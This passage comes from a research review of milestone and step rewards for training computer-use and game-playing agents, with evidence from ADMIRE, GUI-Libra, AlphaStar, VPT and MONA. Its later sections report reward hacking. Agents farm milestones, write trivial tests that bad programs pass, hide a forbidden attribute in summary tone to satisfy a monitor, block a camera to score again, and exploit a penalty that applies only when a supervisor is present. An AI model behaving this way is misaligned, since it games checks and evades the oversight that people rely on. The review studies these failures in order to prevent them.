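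On ALFWorld, a 1.5B agent trained with this reward completed 96.9 percent of tasks, compared with 86.9 percent for one trained equally long with GiGPO. The GiGPO agent had peaked at 90.2 percent earlier in training, so the gap between the best versions is smaller. With a 7B model, the scores were 98.6 and 98.1 percent. These results also come from single training runs.

One ablation changed only how the requirements depended on each other. On WebShop, the 1.5B agent completed 63.2 percent of tasks when size, scent and price could be independent, but 49.0 percent when the method arranged the requirements in a single chain, in the order the attempt dealt with them. This 14-point gap is far larger than any difference between human and model-written lists in ADMIRE. ADMIRE used an ordered list for both, so it could not have shown whether people or models are better at deciding which steps are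 independent. The better arrangement still scored below GiGPO, which completed 65.9 percent after the same number of training steps. Removing the cap on rewards raised the agent's score to 67.7 percent.

A good structure does not guarantee a useful reward. In a question-answering task with a search tool, an agent rewarded for finding the necessary facts began to search repeatedly without answering. It answered 36.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 39.5 percent for GiGPO. With added rewards related to committing to an answer, it reached 41.6 percent.

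Six reviewers checked 54 of the labels, chosen to include difficult cases, and judged 63 percent correct, 22 percent slightly wrong and 15 percent seriously wrong. Some of the human work also shifts from writing milestone lists to writing instructions for the labeling model. With the first version of these instructions, 12 percent of failed ALFWorld attempts got nearly full credit. After the researchers added rules about counting objects and checking that the agent had the right one, the figure fell to 2 percent.

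Labeling an attempt takes one model call. On ALFWorld with the 1.5B agent, the researchers labeled only failures, so calls fell from about 116 to 14 per training step as the agent improved. They also trained an 8B model to imitate the larger labeling model. Agents learned about equally well from either model's labels, so a developer could avoid paying for a large model throughout training.

### Other direct comparisons

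*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) compares human-written and model-written subgoals in TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft in which the agent crafts an item from ingredients. Both kinds came from the same demonstrations. A language model read 50 of them and wrote a program that splits any demonstration into subgoals. The researchers wrote a rule that sets a subgoal each time the demonstrator crafts an intermediate item. One small neural network then learned to propose subgoals, and another learned to reach them.

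The agent succeeded 58 percent of the time with the human rule, 56 percent with the model's program and 28 percent without subgoals. If the test used all 1,000 demonstrations that the researchers had set aside, the two-point gap is about one standard error. As in ADMIRE, people and models were summarizing solutions that somebody else had supplied, and they did about equally well.

Lu and colleagues also tested consistent errors, whereas the BEACON and grid-world experiments used random ones. They replaced a quarter of the item names in the subgoals with wrong ones and used the same wrong names throughout training and testing. Success fell to 9 percent, compared with 28 percent without subgoals. The damage might be smaller in a method like ADMIRE, because a milestone reward only adds to the credit for an action, whereas the TextCraft agent had to act on each subgoal.

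In the remaining comparison, from *ProgRM*, the environment's own milestones led those extracted from demonstrations by a margin that could also be chance.

None of these experiments includes a list that a model proposed before seeing any solution, as in MiRA, so they don't show how that approach compares with human lists or lists drawn from the agent's own successes. The hours people spent writing the lists aren't reported either, so it's unclear whether automatic lists save much. They might not for a benchmark of 116 tasks, since writing the lists by hand at 15 minutes each would take 29 hours and cost about $700 at *ORCA*'s rate of pay.

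The tests are also too small to reliably detect a true difference of 2.6 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at ADMIRE's success rates, researchers would need about 5,700 test attempts for each agent, roughly 50 times the number of tasks in AndroidWorld. They would also have to repeat the training several times with each kind of list, because two runs with the same list can differ by more than 2.6 points.

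## Tests of whether agents learn only the annotated route

BEACON outperforms imitation by a large margin, which suggests that milestone training does more than teach an agent to copy a solution. But success rates can't show which routes an agent uses. That evidence has to come from its behavior, such as how many routes it still uses after training and what it does when its usual route is closed.

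### Rewards for matching every recorded action

The strictest possible milestone list makes every action in a recorded attempt a milestone. *UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) and *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with rewards of this kind. In *GUI-R1*, the agent sees a screenshot from a recording, the task and the earlier actions, then chooses the next action. It earns a point for choosing the same type of action as the recording, another for clicking inside the recorded button, and another for typing text similar enough to the recorded text.

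This kind of training takes few resources because it needs no live phone or website. But the agent never carries out its action, so the reward can't be based on whether the action works. Suppose the agent has typed a search query and the recording continues by pressing Enter. Two of the agent's eight proposed actions press Enter, four tap the magnifier icon and two do something useless. If a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, GRPO gives pressing Enter an advantage of +1.73 and every other action −0.58. Tapping the icon therefore gets the same penalty as a useless action, although it works as well as pressing Enter.

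The problem is larger when the agent gets only the overall goal than when the instruction names a single action, such as "click the confirm button", because such an instruction usually has only one right answer. The tests in *GUI-R1* can't reveal the problem because they also score each action against a reference answer, so an agent that could only copy the recordings would get a perfect score.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *CoCo-Agent*, checked by hand how often an action that differs from the recording is a mistake. Of the first 500 actions that their agent predicted on a set of recorded phone tasks, 118 differed from the recording. Of these, 54 contradicted the recorded attempt. The other 64 were consistent with the goal, and 25 of those would have led to a screen similar to the next one in the recording. A reward for matching the recording would therefore have given no credit to 64 of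 the 446 acceptable actions, about one in seven. If only the 25 count as valid alternatives, the figure is about one in 16.

Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, looked for errors in a widely used set of phone recordings by examining the cases that three strong agents had all failed. They report that 8.12 percent of samples had several valid actions but only one was counted as correct. They put the total share of flawed samples at about 30 percent in one place and over 70 percent in another, so it is unclear what the 8.12 percent is a share of. Correcting the labels and instructions raised five agents' scores by 3.1 to 6.2 points, but this gain also includes corrections to labels that were wrong. Scores rose more, by 6.9 to 11.5 points, when a click was accepted anywhere on the right button, as in *GUI-R1*, instead of at one exact point.

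One remedy is to record more than one right answer. *OpenCUA* (2025) includes a test of 100 computer tasks in which people listed several valid actions for each step. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several people's recordings of a phone task into a graph at the screens they share, and an agent succeeds if it reaches the end of the graph. If two recordings share a screen halfway through, the agent can follow the first half of one and the second half of the other, so two recordings provide four routes. *ProgRM*'s separate recipes would not combine like this. *OpenCUA* and *ElderBench* use their extra answers only for testing, and neither can accept a route that nobody thought of.

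### When matching improves and the agent gets worse

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call a matching reward "partially verifiable". A match shows that an action is valid, but a mismatch does not show that it is wrong. They prove a lower limit on the agent's chance *J* of completing a task:

*J* ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*)

Here *H* is the maximum number of steps, and *C* measures how much the screens the agent visits differ from those in the recordings. *M* is the agent's average chance of choosing the recorded action, and *η* is its average chance of choosing another valid one, so its average chance of making a mistake at each step is 1 − *M* − *η*. The proof assumes that every failed attempt contains at least one mistake.

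Suppose tasks take up to 10 steps and the agent visits the same screens as the recordings, so that *C* is 1. If *M* is 0.90 and *η* is 0.08, the agent completes at least 80 percent of tasks. If training then raises *M* to 0.94 and lowers *η* to 0.02, the matching score improves by 4 points, but the guaranteed success rate falls to 60 percent because the agent's rate of valid alternatives drops by 6 points.

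Yang, Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained agents on 40,000 recorded steps. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages the agent from moving far from its starting model. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent. The middle columns give the percentage of recorded phone steps it matched on its first try and in at least one of four tries.

| Training | First try | One of four tries | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
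|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.5 | 64.6 | 13.0 |
| No penalty | 49.8 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| Penalty of 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 20.0 |

Without the penalty, the agent matched the recording more often on its first try but less often within four tries, so its tries had become more alike. On recorded web tasks, both match rates rose, but the gap between them shrank from 9.3 to 5.4 points.

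Matching rewards were still useful overall, since even the agent trained without a penalty completed more AndroidWorld tasks than before. But its performance on AndroidWorld declined during training while the training reward kept rising. The matching score also correlated less with task success across saved versions of the agents, at 0.63 without the penalty compared with 0.89 with it. The penalty does not specifically protect other routes, because the starting model had already learned from recordings.

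A second change targets the ambiguous mismatches. It multiplies every negative advantage by a factor that depends on how many of the group's actions matched the recording. The factor is small when few match, because the agent may be choosing a different valid action, and approaches 1 when nearly all match, because the few that don't are probably mistakes. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter agent's completion rate rose from 39.1 to 42.6 percent on AndroidWorld tasks and from 22.2 to 24.4 percent on a set of simulated websites. The AndroidWorld gain is about four tasks. The researchers also say the method is sensitive to its settings.

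### Outcome rewards reduce variety too

Milestones may not be the reason an agent always takes the annotated route after milestone training. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that outcome rewards also reduce the variety of a model's correct solutions. They wrote problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph, and a program that identifies which solution a model has given. They measured variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different, 1 − Σ*q*², where each *q* is one solution's share of the correct answers. A model that splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions scores 0.5, while a 90/10 split scores 0.18.

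Training a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms on five kinds of problem reduced the variety of its solutions in 14 of the 15 cases. In the most extreme case, the model could solve 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training and 22 afterwards. Larger models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on all 1,024 attempts at graph problems, but 95.1 percent of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical.

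They explain this as a feedback loop. Suppose five of a model's eight attempts succeed with solution A, two succeed with solution B, and one fails. Each success gets the same advantage, but training pushes the model towards A five times and towards B only twice, so A is even more common in the next round. Once B stops appearing, nothing in the reward brings it back.

These problems have a single answer rather than a series of actions. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can narrow in the same way, because training favors a few reliably rewarded behaviors, which makes other valid strategies less likely to appear.

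A fair test of milestones therefore has to compare agents trained on milestones with agents trained on outcomes, not with the untrained model. It also matters which route the agents narrow to, not just how much they narrow, because outcome rewards favor whichever successful route the agent already uses most, while milestone rewards also favor the listed one. On GitLab, researchers could give two agents both a browser and a command line, train one on outcomes and the other on the four-step list, and count how often each uses the web form. The main results for MiRA, BEACON and ProCredit are success rates, which don't show which routes the agents took. MiRA reports that 40 percent of successful attempts lacked at least one milestone, but this doesn't settle whether agents learn only the listed route, since checker errors could explain some of those cases.

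### What happens when the usual route is closed

Fu, Cao and colleagues tested whether variety is useful. Their baseline was a 7-billion-parameter agent that learned ALFWorld with GiGPO, which uses no milestones. They trained other agents with a bonus for attempts that differ from the rest of the group. The researchers choose what counts as different, such as the places the agent visits or the types of action it uses. With the bonus for visiting different places, the measure of location variety rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6 to 90.5 percent.

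They then tested the agents on ALFWorld tasks that they had confirmed could be solved in another way. When the user restricted where the agent could go, the agents trained for variety completed the task within those limits 8.3 percentage points more often than the GiGPO agent. When something in the environment was disrupted, they succeeded 7.5 points more often. On ordinary tasks, the versions trained with the main bonus setting did no better than GiGPO and sometimes worse, so an ordinary test would not have shown the advantage.

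None of these agents learned from milestones, so the experiment shows how narrow habits can hurt performance but not whether milestones cause those habits. Researchers could apply the same test to milestone-trained agents. If closing the annotated route lowers their success rate much more than it lowers the rate for agents trained on outcomes, the milestones have probably made them dependent on that route.

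A different remedy is to keep the model from losing routes it has already found. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution and train the model on all of them equally, however often it finds each one. This raised both accuracy and variety. Applied to milestones, this method would keep a separate list for every successful route, whereas ADMIRE replaces the old list when the agent finds a better route.

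### A fixed list and an updated list on one task

The most direct evidence about milestones and routes comes from a case study by Zheng and colleagues. They counted how often the agent reached each of four milestones while learning to delete a note in Markor, a note-taking app. With a fixed list, the agent reached the first two milestones far more often than the other two. With an updated list, it kept reaching all four, even late in training.

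Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent drifted from the fixed route as it learned and then lost the guidance of the later milestones. If so, the case is evidence against the fear that a milestone list confines an agent to the annotated route, because this agent left the route even though staying on it earned more credit.

The list may instead have been a poor match for the task from the start. ADMIRE's checker gives credit only in order, so its recognition errors alone would make hits fall from one milestone to the next, even for a perfect agent. A sharp drop after the second milestone needs a further explanation, but unusual wording in the third would be enough to cause it. The agent could then follow the annotated route exactly and still get no credit for the second half.

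The timing of the hits would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent drifted, it should have reached the later milestones often at first and less often as training went on. If the list was a poor match, those hits should have been rare throughout. Zheng and colleagues describe how hits decline from one milestone to the next, but not how they change during training. The steady hits on the updated list are consistent with either explanation, because GPT-4o revises that list to fit what the agent already does. A single task also can't show which explanation is more common.

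Giving credit in any order would prevent one missed milestone from blocking the rest. At 81 percent recognition, a perfect agent would get credit for 3.2 of the four milestones on average, compared with 2.4 in strict order. Dropping the order helps with recognition errors but not with a real change of route, because an agent that has stopped visiting certain screens can't get credit for them under either rule.

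Reducing the weight on milestones over time makes it easier for an agent to change route. Suppose the listed route takes six steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time, reaching all four milestones when it succeeds and two when it fails. Another route reaches none of them. The table uses ADMIRE's reward rules, with a similarity of 0.8 for each match, to show how often the other route must succeed to earn more reward per step.

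| Training epoch | Weight on milestones | Success rate the other route needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 86% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 82% |

Early in training, the agent would choose a route that works 80 percent of the time over one that works 95 percent of the time. By epoch 200 this bias is almost gone, but the agent may have stopped trying the more reliable route by then, and the feedback loop that d'Aliberti and colleagues describe would make it hard to recover.

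Removing the decay did not harm ADMIRE, but ADMIRE updates its milestone lists, so they can change to match a new route the agent finds. Decay should matter more with a fixed list. A stricter test would remove a fixed list entirely partway through training and check whether the agent then switches to a better route.

### Collecting milestones instead of finishing

An agent that follows the annotated route too closely still reaches the goal, so the problem may not show until someone blocks that route. Milestone farming, in which an agent collects intermediate rewards and neglects the goal, shows up in ordinary training records because milestone rewards rise while the success rate stalls or falls.

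The best-known example of farming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play the game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

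Language-model agents can do this too. In 2026, a search agent from Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept collecting facts instead of answering. The damage was much smaller than in the boat race, because the agent still answered nearly as many questions correctly as one trained with GiGPO. Rewards related to committing to an answer fixed the problem.

The agents in *GUI-Libra* are a less clear case. Their training reward rose while their task success fell, which Yang, Wu and colleagues compare to reward hacking. But the agents trained on separate recorded steps, so they could not repeat a rewarded action in a loop. They probably overfitted to the recorded choices and screens, which is closer to following the annotated route too rigidly.

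Rewarding each milestone only once would have stopped the boat from gaining reward by circling, but the rule has to cover every milestone. Zheng and colleagues' equations cap the reward for any step in a failed attempt at 0.45. But in their printed pseudocode, the pointer stays on the last milestone after the agent reaches it, so each repeat of that action counts as another milestone. With four milestones and a similarity of 0.8, the eighth repeat would receive a reward of 1.02, slightly more than an ordinary step in a successful attempt. Zheng and colleagues don't report that any agent did this, and their actual code may prevent it. Stopping the count at the last milestone would be enough to fix the problem.

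One-time rewards can still be too large. When Zheng and colleagues raised the initial weight from 0.3 to 0.9, performance fell, and they suggest that the milestones had begun to overshadow the goal. This could happen because, at a weight of 0.9, an agent that reaches all four milestones in a six-step attempt and then fails earns an average of 1.14 per step. An agent that succeeds by a route with no listed milestones earns 1. At a weight of 0.3, the same failed attempt earns 0.38. MiRA's agent also did worse at high weights than with no progress reward.

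Keeping the total milestone reward well below the reward for success protects against farming, as does taking credit back when the agent undoes its progress, which is how ProCredit works. Neither method fully stops the agent from following the annotated route. In the expense example, the agent was rewarded only once for each milestone and the reward for success was larger than all the milestone rewards combined, but the agent still preferred the less reliable web form.

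### When the route is part of the task

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to take a particular route. For example, a company may require a manager to approve an expense claim before the accounts office pays it, and an agent that gets the claim paid without approval has broken this rule. The milestone list should then describe the required step, and strict order is an advantage because approval after payment is no use.

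A milestone bonus is a weak way to enforce an approval rule. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each claim that succeeds and 0.1 for getting approval. If it always gets approval, 70 percent of its claims succeed and its expected reward per claim is 0.8. If it skips approval, 85 percent succeed and its expected reward is 0.85, so it will learn to skip approval. A larger bonus could reverse the preference, but then the agent might collect approvals without finishing the claims.

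Making approval a condition of success is safer, because a claim paid without it then earns no reward. The checker needs a reliable record of when the manager approved the claim, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The condition can leave out steps the designer doesn't care about, such as which menu the agent opens, so that the agent can choose its own route between the required points.

In this case, an agent that finds the manager unavailable in the closed-route test should stop and report the problem. An agent that gets the claim paid another way has failed, but a success rate that counts only paid claims would rank it above the one that stopped.

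## Whether human-designed milestones hold agents to human strategies

People can only write milestones for strategies they know about. If the milestone reward keeps an agent from finding better strategies, the milestones limit how good the agent can become. Game-playing systems provide the best evidence, because their developers removed parts of the human guidance and measured the effect.

### What a list can limit

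A milestone list can limit which strategies earn reward, limit which ones the agent tries, or determine which one earns the most reward. It may do one of these without the others.

In the expense example, the milestone list always limits what the agent can earn by emailing the claim. At 0.1 per milestone, it also makes the less reliable web form the best choice. At 0.01 per milestone, email becomes the better choice, because the agent earns an average of 0.81 with it and 0.64 with the form. But the agent has to try emailing to learn this. If it emails one claim in 1,000, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.8 percent chance of including an email, and each round of training on successful form submissions makes emailing rarer.

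*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which step rewards leave the best behavior unchanged. An action's total is the sum of the step rewards that would follow if the agent acted as well as possible from then on. The actions that are best for the final outcome must have strictly higher totals than all others. If a worse action has a higher total, the agent learns the wrong behavior, and if it ties with the best one, the agent may learn either. At 0.1 per milestone, the email and form routes would tie at 1.0 if email succeeded exactly 90 percent of the time, even though the form succeeds only 60 percent of the time. Potential-based shaping meets the condition, while the guarantee for progressive point matching also needs some policy that always succeeds.

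An agent can fail to explore even when no one has given it milestones. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models trained with GRPO in small grid worlds. In one grid, the short path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The model found the short path immediately, and GRPO reinforced it because it scored higher than the other attempts in its group. The model never found the safe path around the tile, although that path was not difficult. The paper attributes this to the model's competence, since a model that can read the grid goes straight to the nearest reward and explores little. A language-model agent may therefore keep using a familiar strategy whatever its milestones are.

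### Go with and without human games

The original AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

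This score overstates the effect of removing the human games, because the developers also redesigned the neural network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that two of the design changes, tested separately, each improved AlphaGo by about 600 Elo points. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about 75 percent of games.

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Its training started from human games, however, and it used hand-designed descriptions of the board and quick simulated games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185, compared with Master's 4,858, and won 89 of their 100 games. Removing the human input apparently did no harm and may have helped. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving out the human games,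 because the programs also differed in other kinds of human input.

The researchers also trained AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict human moves. This player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours, so imitation alone had a limit. An agent that starts from imitation and then learns from results may not have the same limit. The AlphaGo that beat Lee had first learned from human games. Yet its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recount in *MONA*.

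Go is evidence about milestones only by analogy, because the human input was a collection of games to imitate, and no one rewarded the program for reaching particular positions on the way to a win. The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned the game is still suggestive. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals play and later favored new variations. It learned ladders, a type of capture that human players learn very early, only much later in training. A strict checker that required Go skills to appear in the order people learn them would have withheld credit for most of AlphaGo Zero's progress.

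Go is also unusually well suited to learning from outcomes alone. When a program plays itself, one side wins every game, so the program always has a success to learn from, whereas an agent that fails all eight attempts at a GitLab task has none.

### StarCraft and human build orders

AlphaStar, a DeepMind system for the strategy game StarCraft II, provides more direct evidence because its developers rewarded it for following human plans. For *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues collected 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong human players. From each game they extracted the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a summary of everything the player built or used.

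A build order resembles a milestone list with 20 items. During training, the researchers picked a human game at random and rewarded the agent both for winning and for matching that game's build order. They measured the match by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other.

The design was less restrictive than a fixed list. The plan varied from game to game, and each type of plan reward was active only a quarter of the time. In some games, and in the final tests against people, the agent received no plan and chose its own strategy.

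The researchers tested the value of human data in a simplified setup with one map and one pairing of factions. The table shows the agent's rating on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" opponent scores 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitated play | 1,400 |
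| The same, with human build orders and summaries as plans | 1,540 |

Removing the plans lowered the rating by 140 points. By the paper's formula, the agent trained with plans would win about 60 percent of games against the one trained without them. The last row adds both the plans and the rewards for following them, so the rewards alone may account for only part of the 140 points.

Without any human data, the agent was far weaker than the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418, even though self-play gave it wins to learn from. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it clumsily tries air units. It would need to get thousands of steps right before the new strategy worked, which is very unlikely through random exploration. Rewarding the agent for following a build order with air units gives it a reason to practice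 them. The human plans therefore probably widened the range of strategies AlphaStar explored.

Human data may also have narrowed AlphaStar's play. The agent could select groups of units anywhere on the map, which people can't do as flexibly, but it did not seem to take advantage of this ability. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to its training on human data. The imitation and the penalty are more likely causes than the build orders, because they affected every action the agent took.

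DeepMind (2019) reported that the final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, while the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84 percent, so human guidance did not limit the agent to the level of the players it had learned from. But the agent could have reached this rank by carrying out human strategies better than people do, so its rank is weak evidence that it found new strategies.

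The ablation also doesn't test an agent rewarded for the same build order in every game, which is the case closest to an ordinary milestone list. The researchers did train 17 opponents on fixed, hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with flying units, to check whether the main agents could handle unfamiliar play. They evidently expected a fixed plan to keep an agent to one style. A developer who uses a single plan for another reason could unintentionally limit an agent in the same way.

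### Minecraft and the ladder to a diamond pickaxe

To get a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a player normally chops logs, turns them into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table, and makes better and better tools until one of them can mine diamonds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for each item in this sequence, with larger rewards for later items.

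The researchers first trained the agent to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos did not show which keys the players had pressed, so the researchers recorded about 2,000 hours of play by hired players and trained a second model to infer the key presses. Then they trained the agent by reinforcement learning with the ladder rewards, in 10-minute games.

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Result |
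|---|---|
| Random | Almost no reward |
| Imitation of all the videos | Reward of about 13 |
| The same, with further training on early-game videos | Reward of about 25 |
| The same, without a penalty for departing from the imitated play | Stalled after 100,000 games |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of games, collected diamonds in almost 20 percent and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. For people with the same goal and time limit, the rates were 57, 15 and 12 percent.

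The agent that started from random play had the full list of milestones but learned almost nothing. To collect one log, a player facing a tree must attack for 60 consecutive actions. An agent that attacks at random half of the time has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of doing this. Milestones can't help an agent that never reaches the first useful one. MiRA's developers also noted this problem on websites.

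Removing human imitation therefore greatly lowered performance. But every version kept the ladder rewards, so the experiment can't show whether the ladder helped the agent or held it back. Most of the ladder's order also comes from the game's rules rather than human habit. For example, a player can't mine iron without a good enough pickaxe, so requiring the pickaxe first rules out few strategies.

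The ladder also leaves the agent free to choose how it obtains each item. The agent that started from random play sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which skips the logs and planks. Baker and colleagues call this easy but inefficient. The best agent burned wooden pickaxes as fuel once it moved on to iron tools. A reward for pressing particular buttons at the crafting table would have allowed less variety.

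### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the general case against human guidance. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which a person judges an action before seeing its consequences. They argue that this usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent can't discover strategies that the person undervalues. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the action's consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can give a grounded reward for its recipe, while an expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging it.

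Silver and Sutton's argument also covers agents that learn to reason like people. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing it against the world, and they think agents must do the same.

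A milestone prejudges the agent's strategy when it rewards an action because someone expects it to help, as "Open the new-project page" does. A milestone such as "The project exists and is public" rewards a result that the user asked for, so the objection applies much more strongly to lists of steps than to the final-state checks in *OSWorld 2.0* or AppWorld.

Agents can also get past the ceiling when milestones only add to an outcome reward. In the expense example, an agent that finds an email route with a 95 percent success rate still gets more reward by using it than by using the form. Agents have no such way past the ceiling when a person scores every action and ignores the outcome.

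The main reply to Silver and Sutton is that an agent can't learn from successes it never has. Random play failed in Minecraft and achieved little in StarCraft. Training on outcomes also changed nothing when Fu and colleagues tried it on math problems their model could almost never solve. Silver and Sutton's own example of learning from experience, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, combined a grounded reward with human data. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

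Silver and Sutton recognize that human data made exploration less necessary, and they expect better exploration methods to replace it. Silver's new laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, may test this directly. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement by Huang and Lin, describes a system that will learn from its own actions without pre-training or imitation. If such a system mastered long computer tasks, there would be much less reason to use milestones as a source of early successes.

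Developers can also use human guidance to help an agent get its first successes, then relax that guidance. AlphaStar, for example, practiced human plans but competed without them. Milestone lists that change with the agent's own successes, like those of Zheng and colleagues, can also let the agent move on from human strategies.

### Language-model agents that left their lists

Evidence from language-model agents is more limited. Fu and colleagues state that their method lets a model learn strategies "fundamentally different" from the demonstrations. Their shortcutting rule allows this, but their main results are success rates, which don't show how the model's solutions differ from the references.

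MiRA's forum agent departed from its list when it went through a user's profile, but many people would have taken that route too. To show that an agent had gone beyond human strategies, researchers would need to compare its successful attempts with a broad collection of human ones and check that its new methods work better. Silver and colleagues could do something like this in Go because professionals had already recorded and studied many corner sequences, but few computer tasks have a comparable record.

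### Accepting a cap on purpose

An agent that finds strategies people don't understand may also find ways to cheat that people don't notice. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks, since agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that reason less like people may be harder to interpret. They suggest that developers could gradually correct a bad reward using signs of human concern, but this works only if people can see that something is wrong.

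Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to keep agents from learning multi-step tricks for earning reward, even when people can't detect them. An overseer, which may be a person or a model, judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what happens afterwards. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and overseer approval. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier actions. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick that earns reward later, unless the overseer approves of the setup itself.

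The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards:

- **Programming.** A model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write very simple tests that a bad program could pass. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
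- **Loan decisions.** A model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.
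- **A box and a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. By blocking the camera with a box, it could score more than once. The agent learned to do this when training looked many steps ahead, but not under MONA.

In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent also received a reward for the intermediate step. It almost perfectly satisfied the monitor that checked the summaries, but still followed a strategy the designers had forbidden. Human-written rewards for intermediate steps can therefore fail to hold an agent to a human strategy even when the designers want them to. In the programming task, both agents tried the trick with simple tests during training, but only the ordinary one learned to rely on it. MONA changed which strategy was best under the reward and left the agent free to try others.

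MONA also conflicts with grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton want rewards to depend on what happens, while Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good beforehand. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar's team based approval on consequences by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task from each summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because doing so led the frozen copy to better-scoring decisions. Which approach is safer depends on whether the agent can more easily manipulate the measured outcome or the overseer's judgment.

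An agent trained with MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. MONA agents can still do better than agents that only imitate an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the success an expert would have after taking over from the agent, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. At each step it picks the best action for an expert to continue from, which may be better than the expert's own choice. But an unusual move that pays off only if another unusual move follows will look bad, because the expert would not make the second move.

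The experiments don't measure how much this would reduce good performance. The researchers designed all three environments so that an agent could cheat by looking further ahead, so most of the reward lost under MONA would have come from cheating. The grid world does show one real drawback, which is that an agent looking only one step ahead could fail the task when the researchers made the approval less accurate. A somewhat longer horizon allowed it to succeed without blocking the camera.

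MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of January 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They expect the case for using MONA to strengthen as agents become more capable and their overseers catch less of the reward hacking.

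## Agents that set their own milestones

An agent that sets its own milestones can write them for any task, including one that nobody has solved, and change them as it learns. But if reaching a milestone earns reward, the agent can earn more by setting easier ones. Some designs avoid this by giving no reward for reaching milestones, while others keep the reward and add safeguards.

### Agents that choose what to practice

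Agents set their own goals long before language models could act as agents. Hindsight experience replay, a method from 2017, lets agents learn from failed attempts. If a robot arm tries to push a puck to one spot and the puck stops at another, the algorithm stores the attempt again as a success at reaching the spot where it stopped. The robot can then learn to push the puck to a chosen spot even if it has rarely hit its original target.

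In asymmetric self-play, a method from 2017, one copy of an agent performs a task and a second copy has to repeat or undo it. The first copy earns more reward the longer the second takes relative to it. Trivial tasks earn it almost nothing, and it can't set an impossible one because it has to do the task first.

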